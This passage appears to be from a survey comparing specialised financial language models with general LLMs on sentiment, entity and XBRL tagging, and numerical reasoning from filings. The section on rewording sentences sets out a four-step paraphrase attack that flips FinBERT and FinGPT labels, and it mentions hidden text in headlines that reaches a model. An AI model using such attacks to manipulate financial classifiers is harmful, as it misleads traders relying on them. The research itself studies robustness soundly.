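|---|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald's word lists | 64.3 | No |
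| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.3 | Not deliberately |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 88.7 | Not deliberately |
| FinBERT-tone | 91.7 | No |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 92.1 | Not deliberately |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.6 | Not deliberately |
| Araci's FinBERT | 97.2 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | 99.9 | Yes |

Neither Qwen's lead over FinBERT-tone nor Claude's lead over Qwen is statistically significant. A small general model now performs about as well as a specialised encoder on easy sentences from a source that neither kind of model was tuned for.

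Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), two of whom helped build the Hong Kong FinBERT, report the strongest recent result for specialised models in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*. They tested two "decision models", GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Jev from TypeSafe AI, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The prompts described each label in a sentence or so and gave no solved examples. The paper also lists results for BERT and FinBERT with fixed weights and a simple classifier trained on eight labelled examples per label. Together, these results, given as accuracy in per cent, allow a rough comparison of what financial text, general ability and labelled examples contribute on the same task.

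| Test | BERT, eight labels each | FinBERT, eight labels each | GPT-6 Luna, no labels | FinBERT-tone, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports | 47 | 53 | 81 | 93 |
| PhraseBank | 67 | 73 | 96 | |
| FiQA (two labels) | 56 | 59 | 89 | |
| News headlines | 46 | 50 | 65 | |
| Central-bank statements | 37 | 39 | 66 | |

Given the same labels, FinBERT scores two to six points higher than BERT. It was ahead on all eight English tests in the paper, by about four points on average, which agrees with earlier evidence that financial text helps most when labels are scarce. GPT-6 Luna, which has no financial specialisation, scores 15 to 30 points higher than that FinBERT. Full fine-tuning on thousands of labels adds 40 points on analyst reports, though part of that gain comes from training every layer.

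FinBERT-tone's 93% may overstate its accuracy. It was trained on 10,000 analyst-report sentences, the 1,000 test sentences come from the same research group's collection, and the paper does not say whether the two sets overlap. In 2020 the group's models averaged 88% to 89% on analyst sentences held back from training. If that range is closer to FinBERT-tone's true accuracy, its lead over GPT-6 Luna is seven or eight points instead of twelve, which is still well beyond what chance would explain.

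In the same study, the fine-tuned encoder and GPT-6 Luna sorted sentences from 10-Ks into those that look ahead and those that do not. The encoder found 91% of the "non-specific" forward-looking statements, and GPT-6 Luna found 53%. That category covers generic cautions that could apply to almost any company. Researchers chose where to draw its boundary, and the results suggest that thousands of labelled examples teach that convention better than a paragraph of instructions.

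Developers can also train a general model on labelled data. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) compares FinBERT with three general models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five English and Chinese datasets. It reports that the general models can surpass FinBERT after training on a small share of the labelled data, and in some cases without any.

### Leaked answers and misread answers

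PhraseBank has been public since 2013, so the training data of any general model built on a large web crawl may include the test sentences and their labels. Liu, Huang and Yang warn that this could apply to both of their decision models. GPT-6 Luna's 96% is far above the 87% that a single annotator would probably reach on the full collection. Either its 1,000 test sentences come mainly from the easy part of PhraseBank, or the model has already learned the majority's choices.

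PhraseBank scores can vary widely with the choice of sentences. The same version of GPT-4o scores 97.2% in *BizCompass* (2026), a set of business tests, and about 77% in Vamvourellis and Mehta's run on all 4,845 sentences. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the subset and the prompt.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of leakage in other tests. Before any instruction training, some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This happened across 20 benchmarks, and giving those items no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. None of the sentiment studies above measures how much leakage raises a PhraseBank score.

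A new test avoids the problem for a while. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a question set on annual reports, and the set's makers kept the reports, questions and answers off the web until release. The closest equivalent for sentiment is Bisharat and Hean's collection of 221 earnings press releases from 15 large American companies, dated 2022 to mid-2026 and all newer than FinBERT. Nobody labelled the releases' tone, so Bisharat and Hean checked whether each method's scores tracked how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts. Several specialised encoders showed a significant link, and FinancialBERT's was the strongest. Mistral, Llama and Claude also showed positive links. No method's scores tracked the next day's share price. The sample is small, but the results give no sign that the old encoders fail on recent company prose.

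The program that reads a model's answers can distort a comparison as badly as leakage. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) audits FLARE, a suite of financial tests whose scores other researchers often quote. FLARE goes through its own list of labels in order and records the first one that appears anywhere in the model's answer. Another common program records whichever label comes earliest in the answer. Suppose a model writes, "This could be negative, neutral or positive, and I would say neutral." FLARE's list for PhraseBank starts with "positive", so it records "positive", while the other program records "negative", although the model answered "neutral".

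The two scoring rules gave accuracies up to 42 points apart on the same outputs. On PhraseBank, switching rules moved four of seven open models from below the score of a program that always answers "neutral" to above it. FLARE's Headline test is stricter and counts only an exact "Yes" as a yes, so a model that wrote "Yes" twice was marked as answering "No".

FLARE's makers have published 34 Headline scores, and only four are higher than the score from always giving the most common answer to each question: FinMA (0.97), GPT-4 (0.86), Gemini (0.78) and ChatGPT (0.77). Nine others match, to four decimals, the score of a model that never outputs an exact "Yes". FinMA's makers fine-tuned it on data built alongside the test, so it may rank first because it is better at interpreting headlines or because it was trained on the answer format. Cao and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.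 Encoder models don't have this format problem, because their classifier can only output one of the permitted labels.

### Rewording a sentence to change its score

Companies write many of the sentences that these models classify, and they have a reason to make bad news score well. *Sentiment Spin* (Leippold, 2023) used GPT-3 to reword negative PhraseBank sentences so that a word-list method would misclassify them, and this worked almost 99% of the time. Models such as BERT, which take a word's context into account, were robust to the rewording.

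They held up less well against a better writer. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT on PhraseBank, on financial tweets and on a set of news headlines. The method, as tommijohnsen describes it in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, which reviews the version published in 2026, has four steps:

- GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence.
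- A program ranks them, preferring those that GPT-4o represents as close to the original and the target model represents as distant.
- GPT-4o checks that the sentiment has not changed.
- The attackers try at most the best three on the target model.

| Target | PhraseBank accuracy before | After | Predictions changed: PhraseBank | Tweets | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
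| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% | low forties | low forties |

The paraphrases that change FinBERT's label work because the model relies on words of direction, as Araci had already noticed. FinBERT labels a sentence positive if it says a company "narrowed" its net loss, but can label it negative if it says the loss "fell". It can also label a forecast negative if sales are expected "to fall between" two figures. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that FinBERT consistently misjudged phrases such as "smaller loss", which all three OpenAI models judged correctly.

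Successful attacks sometimes make FinBERT label a positive sentence as negative, which would reverse a trade based on that label. They mostly change FinGPT's label from positive to neutral, which would only cancel the trade.

These figures measure deliberate attacks, so ordinary variation in wording would do less damage. GPT-4o judged whether its own paraphrases kept their meaning, and some may not have. The study did not attack a general model in the same way, so it does not show that general models are safer. General models have their own weaknesses. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes headlines containing text that is invisible to people but still reaches the model.

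### Tweets and central banks

A specialised encoder quickly falls behind general models on text unlike its labelled examples. In 2023, *Transforming Sentiment Analysis in the Financial Domain with ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT performed about 35% better than FinBERT, in relative terms, on the study's own dataset. Later general models have long since overtaken the version of ChatGPT it tested.

Tweets are hard for both kinds of model. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 and the RoBERTa tuned for Twitter both scored about 72, and removing the emojis lowered the general models' scores by one to four points. In *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 81% to 84% on a different set of financial tweets and 69% to 77% on 150 FiQA texts, depending on the prompt. On the FiQA texts, changing the prompt moved the score by more than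 financial pretraining usually does.

Central-bank language is harder still. The task is to say whether a sentence from the US Federal Reserve leans towards higher interest rates ("hawkish"), lower ones ("dovish") or neither. GPT-4o scored 63% on this in *BizCompass*, compared with 97% on PhraseBank. In the 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, Jev scored 73% and GPT-6 Luna 66%. FinBERT, given eight examples per label, scored 39%, so its training on filings and analyst reports carried over very little. That benchmark did not include an encoder fully fine-tuned on central-bank labels, which would be the natural comparison.

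### The cost of ten million sentences

Price used to be the main reason to keep a small model. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 costs roughly 300 to 500 times as much as FinBERT per document, and that FinBERT takes about 50 milliseconds per document on a T4, an older Nvidia graphics card.

At that speed, one card takes about 139 hours to process ten million sentences. At an assumed rental price of $0.50 an hour, the job costs about $70. Processing sentences in batches would make it cheaper.

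OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna's decisions and nothing for output. In the 2026 benchmark, a thousand English sentences cost between $0.022 and $0.053, which works out to roughly 220 to 530 tokens per sentence, including the instructions.

| | FinBERT on a rented card | GPT-6 Luna | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 sentences | $0.007 | $0.022–0.053 | $0.021–0.033 |
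| Cost of ten million | $70 | $220–530 | $210–330 |
| Time, one at a time | 6 days | about 75 days | about 93 days |

The general model now costs three to eight times as much as the specialised one, instead of several hundred times as much. Sending 100 requests at once would cut the waiting time from 75 days to about 18 hours, if OpenAI's usage limits allow it.

Labelling the training data can cost more than running either model. Suppose a company wants an encoder for a new kind of text and pays three people $40 an hour to each judge 3,000 sentences, at 30 seconds a sentence. The 75 hours of work would cost $3,000, several times the price of running GPT-6 Luna over all ten million sentences. In return, the company gets more accurate labels. If FinBERT-tone's lead on analyst reports is really twelve points, the general model mislabels 1.2 million more of the ten million sentences. If the lead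 is seven points, the difference is 700,000.

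## Who is better at finding companies, people and amounts in text?

As with sentiment, small models fine-tuned on one kind of document still identify names a little more accurately than general models do, mainly because of the labels they were trained on. Financial pretraining helps most clearly by teaching a model facts about companies, such as stock tickers, though a program can also look these up.

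### Four jobs in one sentence

A model can do four things with this invented sentence: "Maria Lopez, a director of Intel, said the company had repaid $500 million of notes."

| Job | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mark the names | "Maria Lopez" is a person and "Intel" is an organisation |
| Link a name to a ticker | "Intel" is INTC |
| Name the relation between two entities | Maria Lopez is a director of Intel |
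| Tag the number with its accounting label | $500 million is "Repayments of Notes Payable" |

Researchers call marking names in text "named entity recognition". The accounting labels belong to XBRL, a standard that lets software read the figures in a filing. The American list has more than 17,000 labels, and companies must attach the right ones to their accounts.

### BloombergGPT on names and tickers

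Bloomberg's team tested how well models find names and tickers in seven collections of Bloomberg's own text, with 500 test passages from each and 20 solved examples in every prompt. In the ticker test, a model had to list the tickers of the companies mentioned in a passage. The scores are F1.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, average of seven collections | 62.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
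| Tickers, average of seven collections | 64.8 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| Tickers in short news stories | 55.3 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Tickers in filings | 66.7 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 42.9 |
| Tickers in social media posts | 67.3 | 62.6 | 70.6 | 65.9 |

BLOOM, a much larger model, beat BloombergGPT at marking names in six of the seven collections. BloombergGPT did better on tickers, leading OPT by six points and BLOOM by nineteen.

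A model can mark a company's name by copying words from the passage. To give the ticker INTC when the passage says only "Intel", it must have seen the two together often enough in training to have learned the match. Financial news often prints them together, and half of BloombergGPT's training text was financial. People who post about shares often write the ticker instead of the company's name, so the model only has to copy it. On those posts, OPT scored highest and BLOOM scored within two points of BloombergGPT. On the other six collections, BloombergGPT beat BLOOM by 22 points on average.

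The ticker result needs some caution because the correct answers came from a program that links names to companies, not from people. A model that made the same choices as that program would score better. OPT was only a point behind on filings, so general text had also taught it many tickers.

### Rules that a prompt leaves out

A model can read a sentence correctly and still score badly at marking the names in it, because the score also depends on how annotators chose to mark them. Bloomberg's team illustrates this with an invented headline, "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". Annotators have to decide whether to mark the news agency, whether "Mr." is part of the name, whether Twitter is a company or a product, and whether China is a place or an organisation.

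Suppose the annotators skip the news agency, drop "Mr.", and label both Twitter and China as organisations. A model marks "Bloomberg" and "Twitter" as organisations, "Mr. Musk" as a person and "China" as a place. Most readers would accept that answer, but only "Twitter" matches the annotators' labels. Precision is 1 in 4, recall is 1 in 3, and F1 is 0.29. Twenty solved examples may not cover all these cases, but thousands of labelled sentences usually will.

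The loan agreements from the SEC's files show how much such rules matter. Li and colleagues put their own GPT-4 results beside published scores for other models:

| Model | Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 20 in the prompt | 56.7 |
| BloombergGPT | 20 in the prompt | 60.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 in the prompt | 61.0 |
| Small classical tagger | General news | 17.2 |
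| Small classical tagger | Similar loan agreements | 82.7 |

The classical tagger is a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than BERT. It scores each word on clues such as its spelling and its neighbours, then picks the most likely sequence of labels. It beat every large model by more than 20 points when trained on five labelled agreements, but scored less than a third as much as BloombergGPT when trained on news. The likely reason is that every "lender" and "borrower" in this dataset is labelled as a person, so the score of 82.7 would not carry over to other documents.

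Labeled training data also helped models identify relations between entities. Li and colleagues marked two entities in each of a set of sentences from 10-K and 10-Q filings and asked models to choose one of 22 relations. LUKE, a general encoder model designed to represent names, scored a macro F1 of 56.3 after fine-tuning. With ten examples, GPT-4 scored 46.9 and ChatGPT scored 29.5. The 2023 gap between GPT-4 and LUKE is a poor guide to what current models can do, because that gap was nine points and the move from ChatGPT to GPT-4 had already gained 17.

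*Financial Named Entity Recognition* (Lu and Huo, 2025) later compared models on finding names in 201 financial news articles, in which annotators had marked people, places and organisations. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored 87.4 and 87.9. The best general models scored 79.1 with no examples (GPT-4o) and 83.7 with five (Gemini 1.5). The gap was about four points, down from 26 on loan agreements in 2023, though the news set has more conventional labels and would probably have shown a smaller gap in 2023 too. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa had any financial pretraining, so their remaining lead comes from training on labelled examples alone.

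Lu and Huo also sorted the general models' mistakes. Nearly half (47%) were disagreements about what counts as a name:

- **Generic terms (26%):** marking "German car makers" as an organisation.
- **Implied names (11%):** marking "Google Maps" as an organisation because Google makes it.
- **Nationalities (10%):** marking "British" as a place.

The prompt named the three types but did not define them, so a few sentences defining them might have prevented many of these errors. Another 31% were real misreadings, such as mistaking the company Johnson Brothers for a person, and the rest were missed names or wrong boundaries. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much. It lowered the larger Llama model's score from 83.2 to 80.4, partly because the Llama models began to mark words that only hinted at a company.

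### Why splitting numbers hurts tagging

*FiNER* (Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2022) introduced FiNER-139, the standard test for accounting labels. It has 1.1 million sentences from the notes in about 10,000 annual and quarterly reports, and it uses the 139 most common XBRL labels. About 91% of the tagged items are numbers. A model has to rely on the surrounding words to label them, since $4.2 million could be rent, interest or the price of an acquisition.

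BERT has a fixed vocabulary and splits any number that is not in it. It reads "9,323.0" as five pieces: 9, a comma, 323, a point and 0. It labels each piece separately, and the answer counts only if all five labels are right. If each label had a 95% chance of being right, and errors were independent, all five would be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An older type of network that reads whole words scored 77.3 on FiNER-139, against 75.1 for BERT.

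Loukas and colleagues replaced every number with a single token before passing the sentence to the model. In one version, all numbers became the same token. In the other, each number became one of 214 tokens that record its shape, so 53.2 became a token for "two digits, a point, one digit". The shape keeps the number's rough size but not its exact value, which rarely affects the label.

| F1 on FiNER-139 | Numbers split | One token for all numbers | Number-shape tokens |
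|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.1 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| The Hong Kong group's FinBERT | 74.0 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| SEC-BERT | 75.7 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

SEC-BERT is an encoder model trained from scratch on 200,000 filings. When numbers were split into pieces, it scored only 0.6 points above BERT, and the Hong Kong model scored below BERT. Shape tokens, which keep each number whole, added 4.3 points to BERT without any financial pretraining. With shape tokens, SEC-BERT's lead over BERT grew to 2.7 points. This may be partly because SEC-BERT was trained on these tokens throughout pretraining, and BERT only during fine-tuning.

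The labels contain mistakes, which limits how high a score can usefully go. One sentence in FiNER-139 says that leases run from 1 to 16 years, but the company labeled only the 1. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier accounting research that found wrong amounts, wrong signs and missing elements in companies' XBRL data. A tagger may be most useful for suggesting labels to an accountant. When the accountant has already picked the number, SEC-BERT's top ten suggestions include the right label 99.4% of the time.

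### Written rules for general models

General models can learn such labelling rules without any change to their weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a method in which a model attempts labelled training questions, compares its answers with the correct ones, and writes what it learned into a growing set of notes. The notes then go into the prompt for the test questions. These are accuracies on FiNER labels:

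| General model | No notes | Notes written without the correct answers | Notes written with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5% | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 64.2% | 64.9% |

The 81.0% and SEC-BERT's 82.1 do not show which model is better, because one is accuracy and the other is F1. The table does show that the labels still matter when the model receives them as written rules. DeepSeek gained almost nothing from notes written without the answers, and only 1.6 points from a prompt filled with solved examples and no notes.

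Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, used a more flexible way of writing the guidance and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 58% to 75% on a smaller selection of FiNER questions. Guidance of about 1,500 tokens, roughly two pages, was enough to reach 73%. Guidance developed with DeepSeek also raised the score of Gemma 3, a far weaker model with 4 billion parameters, from 17% to 65%. Much of what these models lacked was probably knowledge of how the labels distinguish similar amounts, which a few pages can explain.

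### The full list of labels

FiNER-139 covers only the common labels and leaves out tables. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 recent 10-Ks, including their tables, and all 17,688 labels in the American list. A model first had to find the amounts. For each amount, a search program then picked the 200 labels with the most similar descriptions, and the model chose one of them.

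| Model | Finding amounts (F1) | Choosing the label (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.2 | 9.1% |
| Fino1-8B, a finance model | 18.8 | 8.1% |

The finance model did worse at both steps than a general Llama of the same size. Much of the difficulty in choosing labels came from the search, whose 200 candidates included the right label only about a third of the time. But even when the right label was sure to be on the list, DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly only 21% of the time.

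Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SEC-BERT for the whole task. It scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 when every amount counted equally (an F1 of 17.8 against 11.6) but lower when every label counted equally (2.0 against 6.6). Fine-tuning works for labels that appear often in the training data, while a general model does better on rare ones because it can use their descriptions.

*XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small fine-tuned model with GPT-3.5. The small model writes a description of the expected label, a search finds the ten closest official descriptions, and GPT-3.5 votes on them over several rounds. With 2,794 possible labels, the system's first choice was right 86.2% of the time. The same steps without the vote reached 83.5%, and the method from the FiNER paper reached 67.4%.

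### Current models and complete answers

The newest general models rarely confuse accounting concepts when choosing from a short list. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2025 annual reports in English, French and Greek from 90 companies. The models picked the right concept out of four between 97.3% and 99.4% of the time.

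Finding every figure that belongs to a concept was harder. Even when a model had recognised the concept, it missed at least one matching figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of cases. A typical error would be to give this year's revenue but not last year's, which a reader needs to calculate growth. Each case had about eight figures, so if the errors were independent, these rates would mean missing roughly 4% to 7% of the figures. Qian and colleagues also compared finance-specialised models with their own base models and found only limited gains.

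Models can fail completely when the answer is long. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on reading a PDF and filling in a form in JSON, a format that other software can process. The form for a 10-K or 10-Q has 369 fields, and a complete answer contains about 1,300 values. None of the models produced a valid form. On credit agreements of 100 to 250 pages, where the form has 13 fields, the GPT and Gemini models got more than 80% of the fields right. The scoring accepted "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation", so the models were not penalized for not knowing an annotator's conventions. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage the long form. A user can also split it into shorter forms.

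Encoder models have trouble with tables. In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026), BERT scored an F1 of zero at extracting cash balances from 10-Ks. After the tables were converted to plain text, it could not match the year in a column heading to the number below it. Hand-written search patterns scored 4.9%.

### A company register instead of memory

BloombergGPT's lead on tickers is the best evidence in this group of tasks that financial pretraining gave a model information the prompt did not. But a ticker looked up in a register is easier to keep current than a memorised one, because a change means updating one row. Facebook's parent company changed its ticker from FB to META in June 2022, a month before BloombergGPT's training text ends, so that text would have contained the old ticker far more often than the new one.

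In *Extracting Structured Insights from Financial News* (2024), a general model extracts the company names from an article and a separate step maps them to tickers. JPMorgan built its own linking model, which Ding, Chaudhri and colleagues (2024) describe in *JEL*. The model compares the spelling and meaning of a name in the news with the companies in the bank's database, and the bank uses the matches to send alerts. Ding and colleagues explain that existing linking tools were tuned to entities with Wikipedia pages and did not work well for the companies the bank needed. A model's memorised knowledge probably has the same weakness, since the model will have read little about small or private companies.

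Looking up "Delta" in a company register can return both the airline and the Taiwanese electronics maker, without showing which one a headline refers to. The rest of the article usually makes that clear, so a general model can choose between them.

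## Does reading filings teach a model to reason with the numbers in them?

Training on financial text adds little to a model's ability to calculate with the figures in a filing. The large gains since 2021 have come from better general models and from letting them write out their steps. Small models also improve with practice on problems whose answers a program can check, but some kinds of practice make them worse.

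### One question in full

Black Knight, an American company that makes software for mortgage lenders, printed a table in its 2019 annual report that includes these rows, in millions of dollars:

| | 2019 | 2018 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenues | 1,177.2 | 1,114.0 | 1,051.6 |
| Net earnings | 108.8 | 168.5 | 254.2 |
| Net earnings attributable to Black Knight | 108.8 | 168.5 | 182.3 |

A FinQA-style question might be "By what percentage did the profit belonging to Black Knight's own shareholders change from 2017 to 2018?"

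| Step | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the row | Net earnings attributable to Black Knight | Financial knowledge, because plain "net earnings" can include profit that belongs to outside owners of a subsidiary |
| Choose the columns | 182.3 for 2017, 168.5 for 2018 | Careful reading, because the newest year comes first |
| Choose the formula | (new − old) ÷ old | School mathematics |
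| Calculate | (168.5 − 182.3) ÷ 182.3 = −0.0757 | Arithmetic |
| Give the unit and sign | −7.6%, a fall | Care with units, because the millions cancel out and the decimal becomes a percentage |

Only the first step needs financial knowledge, but a mistake there leads to a badly wrong answer. Using the "net earnings" row gives a fall of 33.7%, and swapping the two years gives a rise of 8.2%.

An analyst would also read the footnote, which says that net earnings in 2017 included a one-off tax benefit of $110.9 million, so the change in profit may be a poor measure of how the business was doing. FinQA does not test whether a model can make that judgement.

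Most FinQA questions are no harder than this one. Chen and colleagues found that 59% of the solutions take one operation and another 33% take two. Units cause more trouble than the arithmetic. One question asks what share of a $1.4 billion credit facility a $945.5 million portion makes up. The answer is 945.5 ÷ 1,400, or 67.5%, but the model they tested divided 945.5 by 1,000.

They also examined 50 wrong answers from their best model. About 15% came from failing to find the right facts on the page. The rest split evenly between missing financial knowledge, such as the meaning of a term, and faulty numerical reasoning, such as matching a figure to the wrong year. Even if reading filings supplied all the missing knowledge, it would directly address only about two fifths of the errors.

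### BERT with and without financial news

FinQANet, the system Chen and colleagues built for FinQA, used one model to pick the relevant sentences and table rows and a second to write a formula, which an ordinary program then calculated. When the second model had to give the number itself, it was right 0.3% of the time.

They tried several encoder models in the second part. The system answered 50.1% of the questions correctly with Araci's FinBERT and 50.0% with ordinary BERT, a difference of about one of the 1,147 questions. FinBERT's formulas were slightly worse, with 47.5% correct against 48.0%. A larger general model, RoBERTa-large, answered 61.2% of the questions correctly.

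Chen and colleagues attributed FinBERT's poor results to the small collection of news it was trained on. Training on more text has not helped much since. In the retest by Choe and colleagues, the best financial model gained only 2.3 points on FinQA.

### The 2023 scores

Two years later, general models could do the calculation themselves. Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on FinQA and its conversational version, ConvFinQA, and compared the results with published scores. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

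| | ConvFinQA | FinQA, no written working | FinQA, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 43.4 | | |
| ChatGPT | 59.9 | 48.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| FinQANet, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 61.2 | |
| Human experts | 89.4 | 91.2 | |
| Untrained online workers | 46.9 | 50.7 | |

The table swaps the two FinQANet scores that Li and colleagues printed because they were probably reversed. Li and colleagues give 68.9 for FinQA, but the FinQA paper reports 61.2 for the same system. With the scores swapped, GPT-4 beats the fine-tuned system by more than seven points on FinQA without writing out intermediate steps, rather than tying with it as in the printed table.

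BloombergGPT trailed ChatGPT by 16 points and GPT-4 by 33, even though its prompts included the correct answers to earlier questions in each conversation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to rely on their own earlier answers. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of training on financial text.

Having the models write out their working raised ChatGPT's FinQA score by 15 points and GPT-4's by nine, with no change to either model's weights. No financial pretraining described so far has produced a gain of that size on FinQA. Written working also makes arithmetic errors easy to see. In one ConvFinQA answer, ChatGPT got every intermediate figure right, then added 753, 785 and 1,134 and got 3,672 instead of 2,672.

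The human score of 91.2% is the average score of two finance professionals who each answered 200 questions. They gave the same answer about 93% of the time, so some of the gap between their score and 100% comes from ambiguous questions.

### Where general models stand now

The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on the full versions of FinQA, FinanceMath (problems that require financial formulas the question does not supply) or DocMath-Eval (calculations from short and long company documents). Researchers still use FinQA to compare methods. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (November 2026) uses it to test ways of repairing a model's wrong answers. Harder tests have become more useful for comparing models. The 238 hardest problems in *FinanceReasoning* (2025) take ten operations on average, while FinQA's annotators could use at most five per problem.

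Three newer tests show roughly how far general models have come:

| Test | Task | Best general models |
|---|---|---|
| Mock CFA exams, December 2025 | 980 questions from practice exams for investment analysts | Level I: Gemini 3.0 Pro, 97.6%; Level II: GPT-5, 94.3% |
| FinSheet-Bench, March 2026 | Questions about financial spreadsheets | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4%; GPT-5.2, 80.4% |
| RiskReason, November 2026 | 205 invented problems in financial risk | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 90.2%; GPT-6 Astra, 88.2% |

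In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that all six of the newer models they tested passed all three levels of the CFA (Chartered Financial Analyst) exams. A January 2024 version of ChatGPT failed every level in the same tests. On Level III, which is partly essay-style, the best scores were 86.4% on multiple choice and 92.0% on written answers, though another model marked the written answers and may have favoured long ones.

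Among the newer models, GPT-5 and Grok 4 made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods at the first two levels. The strongest models did worst on professional ethics, with error rates of about 17% to 21% at Level II.

Models still do better on spreadsheets when they write out their working. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% when it answered directly, only 3.6 points above the much older GPT-4o. With reasoning switched on, it scored 80.4% but produced about eleven times as much output.

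*RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou et al., 2026) presents problems in which the result of one step changes the next step. Suppose a bank has $50 million in liquid assets and expects $45 million to flow out in a crisis. Its liquidity coverage is 50 ÷ 45, or 111%. If a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of the assets, coverage drops to 42 ÷ 45, or 93%. A model that divides correctly but leaves out the downgrade will get 111% and wrongly classify the bank as safe.

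Current models make mistakes of this kind. In one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated a 23.6% chance of default under stress, then compared the wrong figure, 13.4%, with the 15% warning limit and reported no breach. The scoring is fairly strict, since each model had one attempt and an answer counts as right only if every requested item is right.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the tests. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 FinQA answers marked wrong and attributes seven to the reference answer or the question, nine to retrieving the wrong facts, and the rest to faulty logic. Some of the answers classed as faulty logic follow a different convention from the reference answer, as when a model reports a signed change and the reference gives its absolute size.

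If the same 7% applied to GPT-4's errors on FinQA in 2023, that would be about 1.5% of all questions (0.07 × 22%). This would hardly affect a comparison between 43% and 76%, but it would matter a good deal in ranking two models that both score above 95%.

In one of the three errors printed in the FinQA paper, the model's method gives the same answer as the reference solution, −6.4%. The question asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's unvested shares. The number of shares fell from 762 to 713, and the value per share was 42 in both years. The reference solution multiplies each number of shares by 42 before comparing them, while the model compared 762 with 713 directly.

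Yousefi and colleagues themselves flag nine of the 205 RiskReason problems for unclear conventions or reference figures that need checking, including one with conflicting definitions of leverage. These make up 4.4% of the test, more than the two-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Adding mathematics to finance

If reading and calculating are partly separate skills, a developer might train them separately and then combine them. Ueda and colleagues tried this in November 2025 with two versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained further, one on financial text and one on mathematics. They merged the weights of each version with those of the original model, then merged the two results, with no more training.

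| Version of Llama-3-8B | Average on 18 financial tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 |
| Finance | 35.9 |
| Finance, blended with the original | 36.5 |
| Finance and mathematics | 38.9 |
| Finance, mathematics and Japanese | 37.8 |

The mathematics version did worse than the original model on these tasks, but blending it into the finance version raised the finance version's score. The fair baseline is the finance version blended with the original, which scored 36.5, so mathematics added 2.4 points. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because Ueda and colleagues chose the blending weights on the same 18 tasks. The improvement was largest on FinanceMath and DocMath-Eval, where one would expect mathematics to help.

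In one example from the paper, only the merged model answered correctly. A table lists a company's gains and losses on some investments as 11 for 2018 and (46) for 2017, where the brackets mean a loss. The question asks for the change from 2017 to 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The answer is 20 − (−46) = 66. The finance version took 42 from a different row and answered 5. The mathematics version wrote about unrelated amounts. The merged model found the loss of 46 and subtracted it correctly, though it first wrongly described that figure as a change between 2016 and 2017.

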